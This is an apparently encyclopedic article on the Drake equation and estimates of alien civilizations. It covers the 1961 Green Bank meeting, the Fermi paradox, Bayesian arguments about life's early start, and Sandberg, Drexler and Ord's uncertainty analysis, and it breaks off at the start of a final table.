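# The Drake equation and estimates of alien civilizations under deep uncertainty

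## The equation and the 1961 Green Bank meeting

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilizations in the Milky Way astronomers on Earth could now detect. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 for a small meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It multiplies seven factors, beginning with the rate at which the galaxy forms stars and ending with the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Astronomers have since measured the first few factors, but those for the origin of life and of intelligence remain so uncertain that serious estimates range from humanity alone to millions of civilizations. This range also matters outside astronomy, because some writers treat the lack of detected signals as evidence about how long technological civilizations tend to last.

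### From Project Ozma to Green Bank

In September 1959 the Cornell physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison published a short paper in *Nature* arguing that radio telescopes had become sensitive enough to pick up transmissions from other stars. They proposed listening at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Hydrogen, the most common element in the universe, emits radio waves at that wavelength, and any civilization with radio astronomy would know it. Cocconi and Morrison acknowledged that the odds of success were hard to estimate, but wrote that "if we never search, the chance of success is zero".

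By then, Drake was building a receiver at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. He had calculated that its new 85-foot dish could detect the strongest signals then leaving Earth from ten or twenty light years away, far enough to reach the nearest sunlike stars. He too chose 21 centimetres, but for a practical reason. Drake (1986), in *Project Ozma*, recalled that the same equipment could be used for an ordinary study of hydrogen clouds, which would shield the young observatory from criticism. The project cost about $2,000.

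From April 1960 the dish tracked two stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. On the first day, less than a minute after the team turned to Epsilon Eridani, a loud noise pulsing eight times a second drove the recorder needles off the scale. It stopped after a few minutes. The team then put a small horn antenna out of the window, and when the pulses returned about ten days later, the horn received them as strongly as the dish did. This meant the source was nearby, probably military electronics on an aircraft. The team detected nothing else in 150 to 200 hours of observing (Drake gave both figures at different times).

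Press attention continued after the search ended. In the summer of 1961 J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Drake to propose a meeting on the prospects for this kind of research. They listed every scientist they knew who was thinking about such research, and Drake (2010) put the total at ten, including themselves. Attendees included Morrison, the young astronomer Carl Sagan, the observatory's director Otto Struve, the neuroscientist John Lilly, who worked on communication with dolphins, and the chemist Melvin Calvin, who learned during the meeting that he had won the Nobel Prize.

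Drake organized the meeting alone, and shortly before the guests arrived he still had no programme. He listed the things one would need to know to judge the chances of a detection, planning a session on each. He noticed that multiplying them together gave the number of detectable civilizations, and he wrote the equation on a blackboard on November 1. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake, quotes the SETI astronomer Jill Tarter in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* (2021) as calling the equation "a great way to organize our ignorance".

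### The formula

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- N is the expected number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way at one time.
- R* is the number of suitable stars the galaxy forms per year. Drake had in mind stars that shine steadily for long enough to let technology evolve.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets.
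- fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of planets with intelligence on which someone develops technology detectable across interstellar distances.
- L is the average number of years for which such a civilization stays detectable.

Each fraction applies only to the planets counted by the one before it. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, express the fractions as conditional probabilities. In their terms, fc is the probability of technology given intelligence, fi is the probability of intelligence given life, and fl × fi × fc is the probability that a habitable planet produces a technological civilization. Multiplying the fractions is valid as long as each refers to the right group of planets. They do not have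 to be independent, although Drake called his topics "utterly independent".

The first six factors together give the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Multiplying this rate by their average lifetime gives the number present at any one time. If one new civilization appears each year and each lasts 10,000 years, the civilizations that exist today are those that appeared during the last 10,000 years, so there are 10,000 of them. *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability (2017)* identifies this as Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. For example, if ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays half an hour, the shop holds five on average.

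Little's law assumes a steady state, in which civilizations have appeared at the same average rate for long enough that disappearances balance arrivals. If they had begun appearing only 1,000 years ago, at one a year, there would be 1,000 of them now, even if each would last 10,000 years. The 2017 paper finds no justification for the assumption, either in observation or in principle. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, considers it reasonable for a recent stretch of up to about 100 million years, during which a galaxy of some 100 billion stars hardly changes. That defence covers values of L only up to about 100 million years. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that the formula breaks down when L is large enough to give more civilizations than stars.

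L measures how long a civilization is detectable, though it can also be misread as how long the civilization survives. The detectable period may be much shorter, because a thriving civilization can become undetectable if it switches to technologies such as cable television, which leaks nothing into space. The period can also be longer than the civilization's lifetime if an automatic beacon outlives its builders. L also depends on the observer's equipment, since a better telescope can detect fainter leakage.

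### The numbers of 1961

The participants went through the factors one at a time. Only the rate of star formation was roughly known, and nobody had yet seen a planet outside the solar system. The table lists their guesses as usually reported, with the running product at each step.

| Factor | Lowest value | Product so far | Highest value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* (per year) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
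| fp | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ne | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| fl | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| fi | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| fc | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| L (years) | 1,000 | 20 | 100 million | 50 million |

The lowest values give one new civilization every fifty years and an N of 20, while the highest give one every two years and an N of 50 million.

Nearly all of that difference comes from L. Its range, from 1,000 to 100 million years, spans five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the other six factors combined span less than one and a half. Drake recalled that the product of those six was roughly 1 per year, which makes N roughly equal to L, or between 1,000 and 100 million civilizations. That was generous rounding, since the highest values in the table give a product of only 0.5. There is also no single agreed record of the guesses. Glade and colleagues use another set of "1961" values,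 in which a new civilization appears only once in a thousand years and an L of 10,000 years gives an N of 10. If the participants were right about the other factors, an error by a factor of ten or even fifty mattered little compared with their ignorance of L. Struve closed the meeting with a toast to the value of L.

The rule that N is roughly L depends on setting both fl and fi to 1. The participants assumed that life begins on every habitable planet and that intelligence follows wherever life begins. If either factor were one in a billion instead, N would fall by nine orders of magnitude and L would matter little. Fifty years later, in an interview in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake still gave both factors as 1.

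He also gave 10,000 years for L. L is an arithmetic mean. In his example, if 99 percent of civilizations are detectable for 70 years and 1 percent send out signals for a billion years, L is about 10 million years, and almost every civilization detectable at a given moment is one of the long-lived 1 percent. Drake accepted the arithmetic but found it "intuitively offensive" that one speculative outlier should settle the answer, so he used the geometric mean, which outliers affect much less, and chose 10,000. The formula doesn't justify this switch, because the number of civilizations present depends on the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean in his example is also only about 80 years.

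His 10,000 is a point estimate, a single best guess that doesn't include its uncertainty. One alternative is to spread probability over a range. A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude in the range the same probability, so on the Green Bank range for L it puts 20 percent on 1,000 to 10,000 years, 20 percent on 10,000 to 100,000 years, and the same on each further factor of ten. An ordinary uniform distribution, which gives every year the same probability, would put 90 percent on values above 10 million years, which is a strong opinion even if the distribution was chosen to express none.

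### The Fermi paradox

If thousands of civilizations or more exist, one might expect some sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have raised the point over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked, "Where is everybody?" Those present later disagreed about what he meant. Herbert York remembered Fermi making a series of estimates, much like Drake's, and concluding that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over. Edward Teller remembered little beyond a remark about great distances.

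The Fermi observation is that no one has found any sign of another civilization. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that observation and a confident expectation of many civilizations, so it does not arise for someone without that expectation.

Radio silence alone makes a weak paradox. Taipei Times (2026) reported in August 2026 that more than 65 years of searching had found no artificial signal. But if N is 10,000 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, only one star in 10 million has a transmitter, so Drake thought a realistic search had to cover about 10 million stars. The effect silence should have on a person's beliefs is the difference between the prior, the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior, the probability afterward. Someone in 1960 might have thought it equally likely that one star in ten had a transmitter Drake could detect and that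 none did. Project Ozma's two stars had an 81 percent chance of being silent under the first hypothesis and were certain to be silent under the second, so their silence lowers the probability of the first from 50 percent to about 45 percent. If the first hypothesis had been one star in 10 million, the result would have left its probability almost unchanged.

Michael Hart's 1975 argument is stronger because it concerns travel. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need a million years to cross it. Even if settlers stopped at each new world long enough to build the next ships, settling the galaxy would take millions or tens of millions of years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so a civilization that started early would have had time to settle it many times over, yet nobody is here. Hart rejected the explanations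 that space travel is too difficult, that others chose not to come, that they lacked the time, and that they had already visited. He concluded that "we are the first civilization in our Galaxy".

Drake's formula assumes that civilizations stay where they arose, and it counts only those detectable now, while Hart's question covers every civilization that has ever existed. At the Green Bank rates, between 20 million and 500 million would have appeared in the last billion years, and by Hart's argument just one that spread and endured should have reached Earth. A short L explains their absence only if practically all of them fell silent before they could settle other stars. The weak point in Hart's argument is its premise that travel between stars is practicable. Robert Gray, who criticizes how later writers have used Fermi's name, holds that Fermi was questioning this premise at that lunch,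 and that no one there disputed the existence of other civilizations.

### Expected and actual numbers

N is an expected value, the average over many moments or many similar galaxies, so it can be a fraction even though the actual number of civilizations is a whole number that varies around it. Glade and colleagues proved that if civilizations arise at random times and independently of one another, the number present follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of rare independent events. Kipping reaches the same result by assuming that births and deaths of civilizations balance.

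If the expected number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy now is N, the chance that there are none is about e^(−N), where e is about 2.718. This comes from dividing N among a very large number M of planets, so that each has a chance N/M of hosting a detectable civilization. The chance that every planet is empty is then (1 − N/M)^M, which approaches e^(−N) as M grows. The galaxy has a 90 percent chance of being empty if N = 0.1, 37 percent if N = 1, and 5 percent if N = 3. The result is approximate for real civilizations, which might not be independent. Glade and colleagues mention that contact with a long-lived neighbour could lengthen a civilization's life.

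Kipping adds a correction because nobody can live in a galaxy with no civilizations. After excluding the empty cases, he finds that the chance of at least one civilization besides one's own passes one half when N exceeds about 1.26. Even for N = 20, the lowest Green Bank value, the chance of an empty galaxy is about two in a billion, and the chance that an existing civilization is alone is about four in a hundred million.

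## The case that civilizations are common

Since 1961 astronomers have measured three of the seven factors, and the results allow for a great many civilizations. The Milky Way turns roughly two solar masses of gas into stars each year. Most stars are lighter than the Sun, so R* is about four stars a year, compared with the Green Bank guess of one. The rate was higher in the past, which matters if civilizations take billions of years to develop. In *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, Westby and Conselice (2020) estimate that the galaxy's stars are 9.8 billion years old on average and that about 97 percent are older than five billion years, which is longer than Earth took to produce a civilization.

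By late 2025 NASA's catalogue held more than 6,000 planets outside the solar system. Surveys imply that the average star has at least one, so fp is close to 1.

ne is harder to pin down, because telescopes easily miss small planets in Earth-like orbits. Astronomers usually count rocky planets in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet's surface could hold liquid water. Steve Bryson and colleagues (2021), in *The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable-Zone Planets around Solar-Like Stars from Kepler Data*, estimated 0.37 to 0.60 such planets per sunlike star, with error bars reaching from about 0.16 to 1.5. Westby and Conselice used older data covering all the common types of star and took 0.19. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, assume that between 10 and 60 percent of stars have a habitable planet, which they describe as covering the most accepted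 current estimates. "Habitable" promises little here, since it refers to size and temperature and leaves open whether the planet has air or water.

Multiplying the three factors gives between 0.4 and 2.4 new habitable planets a year. The Green Bank values gave 0.2 to 2.5, so the participants guessed the astronomical factors well. The biology and L remain uncertain.

### Assuming that Earth is typical

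Westby and Conselice estimate the number of civilizations from the number of suitable planets by making one large assumption, that intelligent life develops on such planets in about the time it took on Earth. The strict version assumes that every star with a rocky planet in its habitable zone and at least the Sun's share of heavy elements produces a civilization sometime when the star is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old.

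The estimate starts with 250 billion stars. Roughly 2 percent are the right age, a little over a third of those have enough heavy elements, and about a fifth of the remainder have a suitable planet, which leaves some 360 million planets. L is set to 100 years, about as long as humanity has used radio. The civilization on each planet therefore transmits for 100 years out of a billion, so one in ten million is transmitting at any moment, and N is 36, with a range from 4 to 211. If these civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, the nearest would be about 17,000 light years away. Most would orbit red dwarfs, small dim stars that may be too unstable to support life for long.

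Westby and Conselice call 36 a lower limit because they chose such a short L. With an L of 10,000 years, the same method gives 3,600. But the limit depends on assuming that fl, fi and fc all equal 1 on these planets. If one suitable planet in a million produced a civilization, N would be 0.000036. The range from 4 to 211 covers uncertainty about stars and planets but not about biology.

In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species in the Universe* (2016), the astronomers Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan avoided this assumption by asking how improbable civilizations would have to be for humanity to be the only one that has ever existed. The answer does not depend on L, since a civilization counts even if it died out long ago. They estimated that the observable universe contains about 4 × 10^21 habitable planets. If each has a chance of 2.5 × 10^−24 of ever producing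 a technological species, the expected number is 0.01. Frank and Sullivan treated that chance as the threshold below which humanity is probably the only technological species that has ever existed there.

The figure is essentially one divided by the number of planets. It makes pessimism look extreme, but it contains no information about how likely a planet is to produce a civilization, and nobody understands the origin of life well enough to rule out a chance of 10^−30. It also covers the whole observable universe. A chance per planet below about one in 60 billion would be enough for humanity to be the only technological species the Milky Way has ever had. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) derives a similar limit from the fact that somebody exists. That fact is evidence against chances so low that observers would be unlikely to exist anywhere, but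 it is evidence for little else.

### Life's early start

Optimists therefore need evidence that fl is large, and some comes from Earth's history. Oceans existed about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed microfossils are 3.465 billion years old, and carbon trapped in zircon crystals may be a sign of life 4.1 billion years ago. Geneticists have dated LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of all life today, to about 4.2 billion years ago. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), LUCA already had a metabolism like that of modern microbes and lived among other organisms. Abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, must therefore have happened earlier. If it were very improbable, we would expect it to have taken longer.

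Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, compared Earth to a gambler who has won a daily lottery without knowing the odds. If all the gamblers in a group have won within twelve days, and one picked at random won within the first three, the chance of winning on any given day is probably not tiny. Allowing up to 600 million years for abiogenesis, Lineweaver and Davis concluded with 95 percent confidence that fl is above 13 percent for Earth-like planets more than about a billion years old.

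Nearly all of that confidence came from their prior, which treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the probability that life begins within the first 600 million years. As with L, a uniform distribution is a strong assumption here. It gives values below one in a thousand a combined probability of only 0.1 percent, and values below one in a billion a combined probability of one in a billion. Repeating their calculation without any information about when life began already puts fl above about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. Including life's early start raises that lower limit to 13 percent.

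A uniform prior is also odd on physical grounds. If a chemist added an unknown compound to a long row of beakers of water, one would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none, because dissolving in half would require finely balanced conditions. According to the astronomy blog Centauri Dreams, Kipping and Geraint Lewis apply this reasoning to planets in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* and expect life to arise on almost all sufficiently Earth-like planets or on almost none. A uniform prior on fl instead puts 80 percent of the probability between 10 and 90 percent.

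Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, showed how much the choice of prior matters by applying three priors to the same evidence. A uniform prior on the rate of abiogenesis implies that life almost certainly starts easily, while a uniform prior on the average waiting time implies that it almost certainly doesn't, and the evidence barely changed either result. They preferred a log-uniform prior, under which life's early start did make it more probable that life starts easily. Even with favourable dates, though, this prior left a 12 percent probability that life takes more than a billion years to appear on average, and extending the prior to lower rates increases that probability.

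The evidence is also weaker than it looks because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers exist. The physicist Brandon Carter raised this point in 1983. Suppose evolution always takes about 3.7 billion years to get from the first microbes to intelligent observers. Plant life on Earth may last only another 0.9 billion years, and animals will die out soon after. Life then had to begin at least 2.8 billion years ago for observers to evolve in time. Observers anywhere would tend to find that life began early on their planet, even if it began on only one planet in a trillion.

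Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, included this effect in his calculation, which gives optimists the best version of their argument. He compared the hypothesis that abiogenesis is typically fast under Earth's conditions with the hypothesis that it is typically very slow. In both cases he assumed that intelligence evolves very slowly, which in his model is the assumption least favourable to optimists.

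Let T be the length of Earth's habitable period, about 5.3 billion years, and let t be the time from its start to the first evidence of life. If abiogenesis and the evolution of intelligence are both slow, then on the rare planets where both happen, every pair of dates in the right order is about equally likely. The evidence leaves each date uncertain by t, so the probability that both fall where Earth's did is 2t²/T². If abiogenesis is fast, only the date of intelligence varies, and the probability is t/T. Dividing t/T by 2t²/T² gives odds of T/(2t) in favour of fast abiogenesis.

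| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (million years) | Odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils | 3.465 | 939 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon (disputed) | 4.1 | 304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of LUCA | 4.2 | 204 | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. He found that, using the LUCA date, the odds in favor of rapid abiogenesis are above 10 to 1 however long Earth stays habitable. Statisticians often call odds that high strong evidence.

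These odds do not depend on a prior, but the probability that life is common still does. Someone who started with even odds would now be 93 percent confident in fast abiogenesis, while someone who started at 100 to 1 against it would still be at about 8 to 1 against. Kipping adds that the LUCA date is a recent estimate that may not hold up under scrutiny, and that Earth's early conditions may themselves be rare. Brewer and colleagues, who reconciled his calculation with earlier ones, conclude that life's early start does not rule out life being rare. Brewer had already found in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that the early start is compatible with abiogenesis having happened only once in the universe.

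A second, independent origin of life would be far better evidence. Earth had to have life for anyone to ask the question, but Mars did not. If fl is one in a million, the chance that a particular neighbouring planet also produced life is about one in a million. Finding such life on the first planet searched would therefore shift the odds between an fl near 1 and an fl of one in a million by a factor of about a million in favour of the higher value, compared with Kipping's 13. The shift would be smaller if astronomers had searched thousands of planets first. Spiegel and Turner worked through the case of Mars and note that a microbe on Earth unrelated to all other life would serve as well. Life on Mars would have to be shown to have a separate origin, because meteorites can travel between Mars and Earth and might have carried microbes with them. Even an independent origin would be almost no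 evidence about fi.

### Intelligence's late arrival

Intelligence appeared late on Earth. The planet is more than 80 percent of the way through the habitable period that Kipping uses, and for most of that time its only inhabitants were microbes. Carter took this as a sign that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star keeps a planet habitable. The two timescales seem unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if they were about equal. If evolution were typically much faster, observers should have appeared early. If it is much slower, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them near the end. Lineweaver and Davis accept that common life is compatible with rare intelligence, though they cite an objection by the astrophysicist Mario Livio that the two timescales may be linked.

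Carter's idea became the hard-steps model. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose average waiting time is much longer than the planet's habitable period. Suppose a planet needs five, each with an average wait 100 times that period. The chance of completing all five in order is about (1/100)^5 divided by 120, or roughly one in a trillion. On planets where all five occur, they are spread fairly evenly through the available time, however hard each one was. The 0.9 billion years left to Earth is about a sixth of its habitable period, as expected after five hard steps.

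This model offers another explanation of life's early start. Flambaum (2002), in a comment on Lineweaver and Davis's paper, argued that the early start is consistent with about ten crucial steps between the simplest life and humans, because the first of many steps tends to come early. Kipping's formula treats everything after abiogenesis as a single step. If there were ten hard steps in all, including abiogenesis, the same reasoning would reduce his figure of 13 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

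Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, applied a Bayesian version of the model to the dates of several transitions, including abiogenesis and the origin of complex cells. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The late arrival of intelligence is not enough to support such a strong conclusion. Kipping, who treated the path from life to intelligence as one transition, found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare, and Brewer and colleagues also call the timing weak evidence. As with fl, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

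Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion would fail if something other than chance explained the long delays. Daniel Mills and colleagues propose such an explanation in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (2025). Animals with large brains need plenty of oxygen, and Earth's atmosphere has had enough for only a small part of its history. Humans may have evolved roughly when the planet first allowed it. Mills and colleagues also question whether transitions that seem to have happened only once really were unique. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving fossils, or the first to succeed may have kept competitors from following.

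This explains the late arrival of intelligence without hard steps, but it doesn't show that there were none. Microbes produced the oxygen, so we would still need to know how likely oxygen-producing photosynthesis was to evolve and how quickly other planets would respond to it. The late arrival does not prove that fi is tiny, but nobody has a comparable argument that it is large.

The geologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that microbes may be common while complex life is very rare. They thought complex life depends on unusual features of Earth, such as moving continental plates, a large moon that steadies the planet's tilt, and a giant planet in the right orbit. Their view challenges Westby and Conselice's figure of 360 million planets. If complex life needs seven independent features, each found on one planet in ten, only 36 of those planets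 qualify, and probably none is transmitting now. It is hard to know which features are necessary, because any planet described in enough detail is unique and biologists have only one example to learn from.

Many scientists nevertheless think that intelligent life exists elsewhere. In *Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*, Peter Vickers and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 500 astrobiologists and a similar number of other scientists. About 87 percent of the astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life probably exists beyond Earth. About two thirds agreed for complex life, and a little under 60 percent for intelligent life. These answers show that the optimists' view is respectable, but they are not strong evidence that it is correct, because the experts have the same single example of life as everyone else. The questions also concerned the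 whole universe, not just the Milky Way. If one habitable planet in 10^15 produced intelligence, it would have arisen about four million times in the observable universe, and we would probably still be alone in the Milky Way.

### The optimists' answer to the silence

Anyone who thinks civilizations are common has to explain why nobody has heard from one. Spahn and Teufl offer an explanation that doesn't require civilizations to behave unusually. In their model, habitable planets move at random between four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" of detectable technology) and can return to earlier ones. They count a signal if it comes from within 500 light years and reached Earth during the past 65 years.

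A simulation ran 100,000 random combinations of values for each assumption about how many stars have habitable planets. If about 60 percent of stars have them, the median probability of having received a signal is under 0.42. It falls below 0.06 if reaching the Space Age takes about as long on other planets as it did on Earth. Across the range of 10 to 60 percent, the corresponding medians are under 0.213 and 0.034.

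The median can mislead here because the results cluster near 0 and near 1, and many combinations make contact almost certain. In one example, with an average Space Age of 1,000 years, the chance of contact is 23 percent. If the risks that intelligent life or a Space Age civilization collapses back to primitive life drop from 10 percent to 1 percent, contact becomes close to certain. Spahn and Teufl also cap the average Space Age at 10,000 years, so their results assume a fairly short L.

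The basic point still holds despite these objections. A sphere 500 light years in radius contains about two million stars, or one in 50,000 if the galaxy has 100 billion. With an N of 10,000, the expected number of civilizations inside it is 0.2, and the chance that it contains none is 82 percent. Silence would be surprising only if signals could be detected from much farther away. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (Civiletti, 2025) considers a simplified galaxy in which every signal that reaches Earth is detected, whatever its distance, though real searches fall far short of this. If one new civilization appeared each year and each transmitted for about 630 years, the chance of at least one detection would be 99 percent.

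None of this answers Hart's settlement argument. The optimists explain radio silence by distance, weak signals and only 65 years of listening. But settlers would have had billions of years to cross the distance, and their descendants could remain after the first civilization had died. Spahn and Teufl exclude this possibility by assuming that every civilization stays on its home planet. A larger N also makes Hart's question harder to answer. Westby and Conselice's 36 civilizations last only a century each, so a new one must appear about every three years to maintain that number. Over a billion years that amounts to 360 million civilizations, and Hart's question applies to each of them.

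## The case that an empty universe should not surprise us

Hart's question is a puzzle only for someone confident that many civilizations have existed. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that this confidence comes from misusing the Drake equation. They observed that most people who use the equation multiply seven point estimates, as if they knew each factor exactly. If some factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, then so is N, and very small values of N deserve a substantial probability even when its average is large.

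### A toy galaxy

Their simplest example uses made-up numbers. The galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. All anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

Someone using point estimates would take the middle value, 0.1, for all nine. The chance per star is then one in a billion, and the expected number of civilizations is 100. The chance that every star is empty is (1 − 10^−9)^(10^11), or about 3.7 × 10^−44, so an empty galaxy would seem paradoxical.

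Sandberg and colleagues instead had a computer pick a random value for each factor, multiply the nine values, and repeat this many times. The galaxy came out empty 21.45 percent of the time. The average expected number of civilizations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But the median is only about 9, and fewer than one draw in five exceeds 100. A few very large draws raise the average (nine factors of 0.2 would give 51,200 civilizations).

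The expected number of civilizations can be small even if no single factor is unusually low. If all nine factors were 0.06, an unremarkable value between 0 and 0.2, the expected number would be 1. Large draws can't make up for small ones, because the chance of an empty galaxy is already almost zero when the expected number is 100. Raising the expected number to 1,000 barely lowers that chance, while reducing it to 0.1 raises the chance to 90 percent. Spreading out the possible values therefore makes an empty galaxy more likely even if the average stays the same.

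All of this assumes that the unknown values are the same for every star. If the nine factors varied independently from star to star, high and low values would average out across the galaxy, and the chance that it is empty would go back to 3.7 × 10^−44. The assumption is reasonable for fl because chemistry works the same way everywhere, so if life is unlikely to start on one Earth-like planet, it is probably unlikely to start on the others.

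### Two estimates for the real galaxy

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation in two ways. For the first, which relied on other people's opinions, they collected dozens of published estimates of N, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million, and recorded the values each had used for the seven factors. A computer picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated the process. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and the tail of low values spanned more than 30 orders of magnitude. N was below 1 in 30 percent of cases and below 10^−10 in 10 percent, the level at which Sandberg and colleagues consider humanity alone in the observable universe.

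This shows how much the experts disagree, but disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. Experts can share a mistaken assumption, and some of the lowest published values have little scientific basis. One is based entirely on the absence of alien probes, so it can't help us judge how surprising that absence is.

For the second calculation, Sandberg and colleagues chose the ranges themselves.

| Factor | Distribution |
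|---|---|
| R* | log-uniform, 1 to 100 per year |
| fp | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | calculated from a rate of abiogenesis with a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| fi | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| L | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion years |

Multiplying the medians of these distributions gives an N of about 2,000, so point estimates would again make an empty galaxy seem impossible. The full distributions give N a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. There is a 52 percent chance that N is below 1 and a 38 percent chance that it is below 10^−10.

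Both calculations treat the factors as uncorrelated. That could be wrong if, for example, life spreads from one planetary system to another, or if a burst of gamma rays sterilizes many planets at once. Sandberg and colleagues tested these two cases and found that they made only a modest difference.

### The spread in fl

The formula for fl is 1 − e^(−λVt), where λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume per year, V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, and t is the number of years available. The product λVt is the expected number of times life starts on the planet, and e^(−λVt) is the chance that it never does. If the expected number is 1, fl is 0.63. If it is one in a million, fl is also about one in a million, and if it is a million, fl is practically 1.

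Sandberg and colleagues argued that each of the three quantities is very uncertain:

- t could be anything from 10 million to 10 billion years, depending on whether life can start only during a brief geological episode or at any time while the planet is habitable.
- V is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude. The right reactions might happen throughout an ocean, or only in thin films near a source of heat where certain molecules are unusually concentrated.
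- λ is the least certain, because the chance of assembling a molecule at random falls exponentially with its length. A given sequence of 50 RNA units is one of about 10^30 possibilities, and a given sequence of 100 is one of about 10^60. Someone who doesn't know which length the first self-copying molecule needed is therefore uncertain by 30 orders of magnitude, before even asking how many different sequences would have worked.

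For λ, Sandberg and colleagues drew a comparison with protein folding. A protein that had to find its shape by trying arrangements at random could take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected sequences that tend to move towards the right shape. Evolution could not provide such a shortcut before life began, though chemistry might have provided another that nobody has found. They settled on a total uncertainty of about 200 orders of magnitude, or two standard deviations of 50 orders of magnitude each on either side of the median.

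They also counted a planet towards fl only if its life could keep evolving. Life on Earth probably began with RNA doing the work that DNA and proteins do now. On other planets, life might stay stuck with a genetic system too limited to produce anything complex.

With a spread this wide, fl is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The chance that it lies between 10 and 90 percent is about 1 percent, whereas Lineweaver and Davis's uniform prior put that chance at 80 percent. Kipping and Lewis's comparison with dissolving a compound in beakers supports this general shape, but it doesn't establish how wide the spread should be or how to divide the probability between the two ends.

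The uncertainty in fl alone is enough to produce the result. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed the other six factors at the most optimistic published values, they still found a 41 percent chance that N is below 1 and a 32 percent chance that it is below 10^−10. Raising the median rate of abiogenesis by ten orders of magnitude made little difference, because the low tail spans many more orders of magnitude than that.

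### Why the reruns disagree

Others have repeated the second calculation and found lower probabilities that we are alone. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, got 48 percent for the galaxy and 26 percent for the observable universe. The software company Lumina also got 48 percent for the galaxy, with a median N of 1.8 rather than 0.32, and could not explain the mismatch after reading the original code. Another independent rerun gave 47 percent for the galaxy and 26 percent for the observable universe.

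None of them identified a cause, but a difference in units would explain it. Statistical software normally measures the spread of a log-normal distribution in natural-log units, each a factor of e (about 2.718) rather than ten. Lumina's published formula uses these units, and fifty of them equal only 21.7 orders of magnitude.

The median values of the six factors other than fl multiply to about 10^3.5, so N is below 10^−10 if fl is below about 10^−13.5. If the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, the chance of that is about 39 percent, close to the 38 percent that Sandberg and colleagues reported. If it is 50 natural-log units, or 21.7 orders of magnitude, the chance is about 27 percent, close to the 26 percent from the reruns. Natural-log units also explain the results when only fl is uncertain. A rerun of that case gave 28 and 15 percent instead of 41 and 32, close to the 29 and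 16 percent that natural-log units predict.

If this is right, the original figures match the spread that Sandberg and colleagues described, and the reruns used a much narrower one by mistake. The chance of being alone in the galaxy barely changed, while the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell by about a third.

### How much depends on the prior

Critics object that the result depends entirely on the prior on fl and that the choice of 50 orders of magnitude has no clear justification. Lumina tested this by changing only the assumption about fl.

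| Assumption about fl | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|
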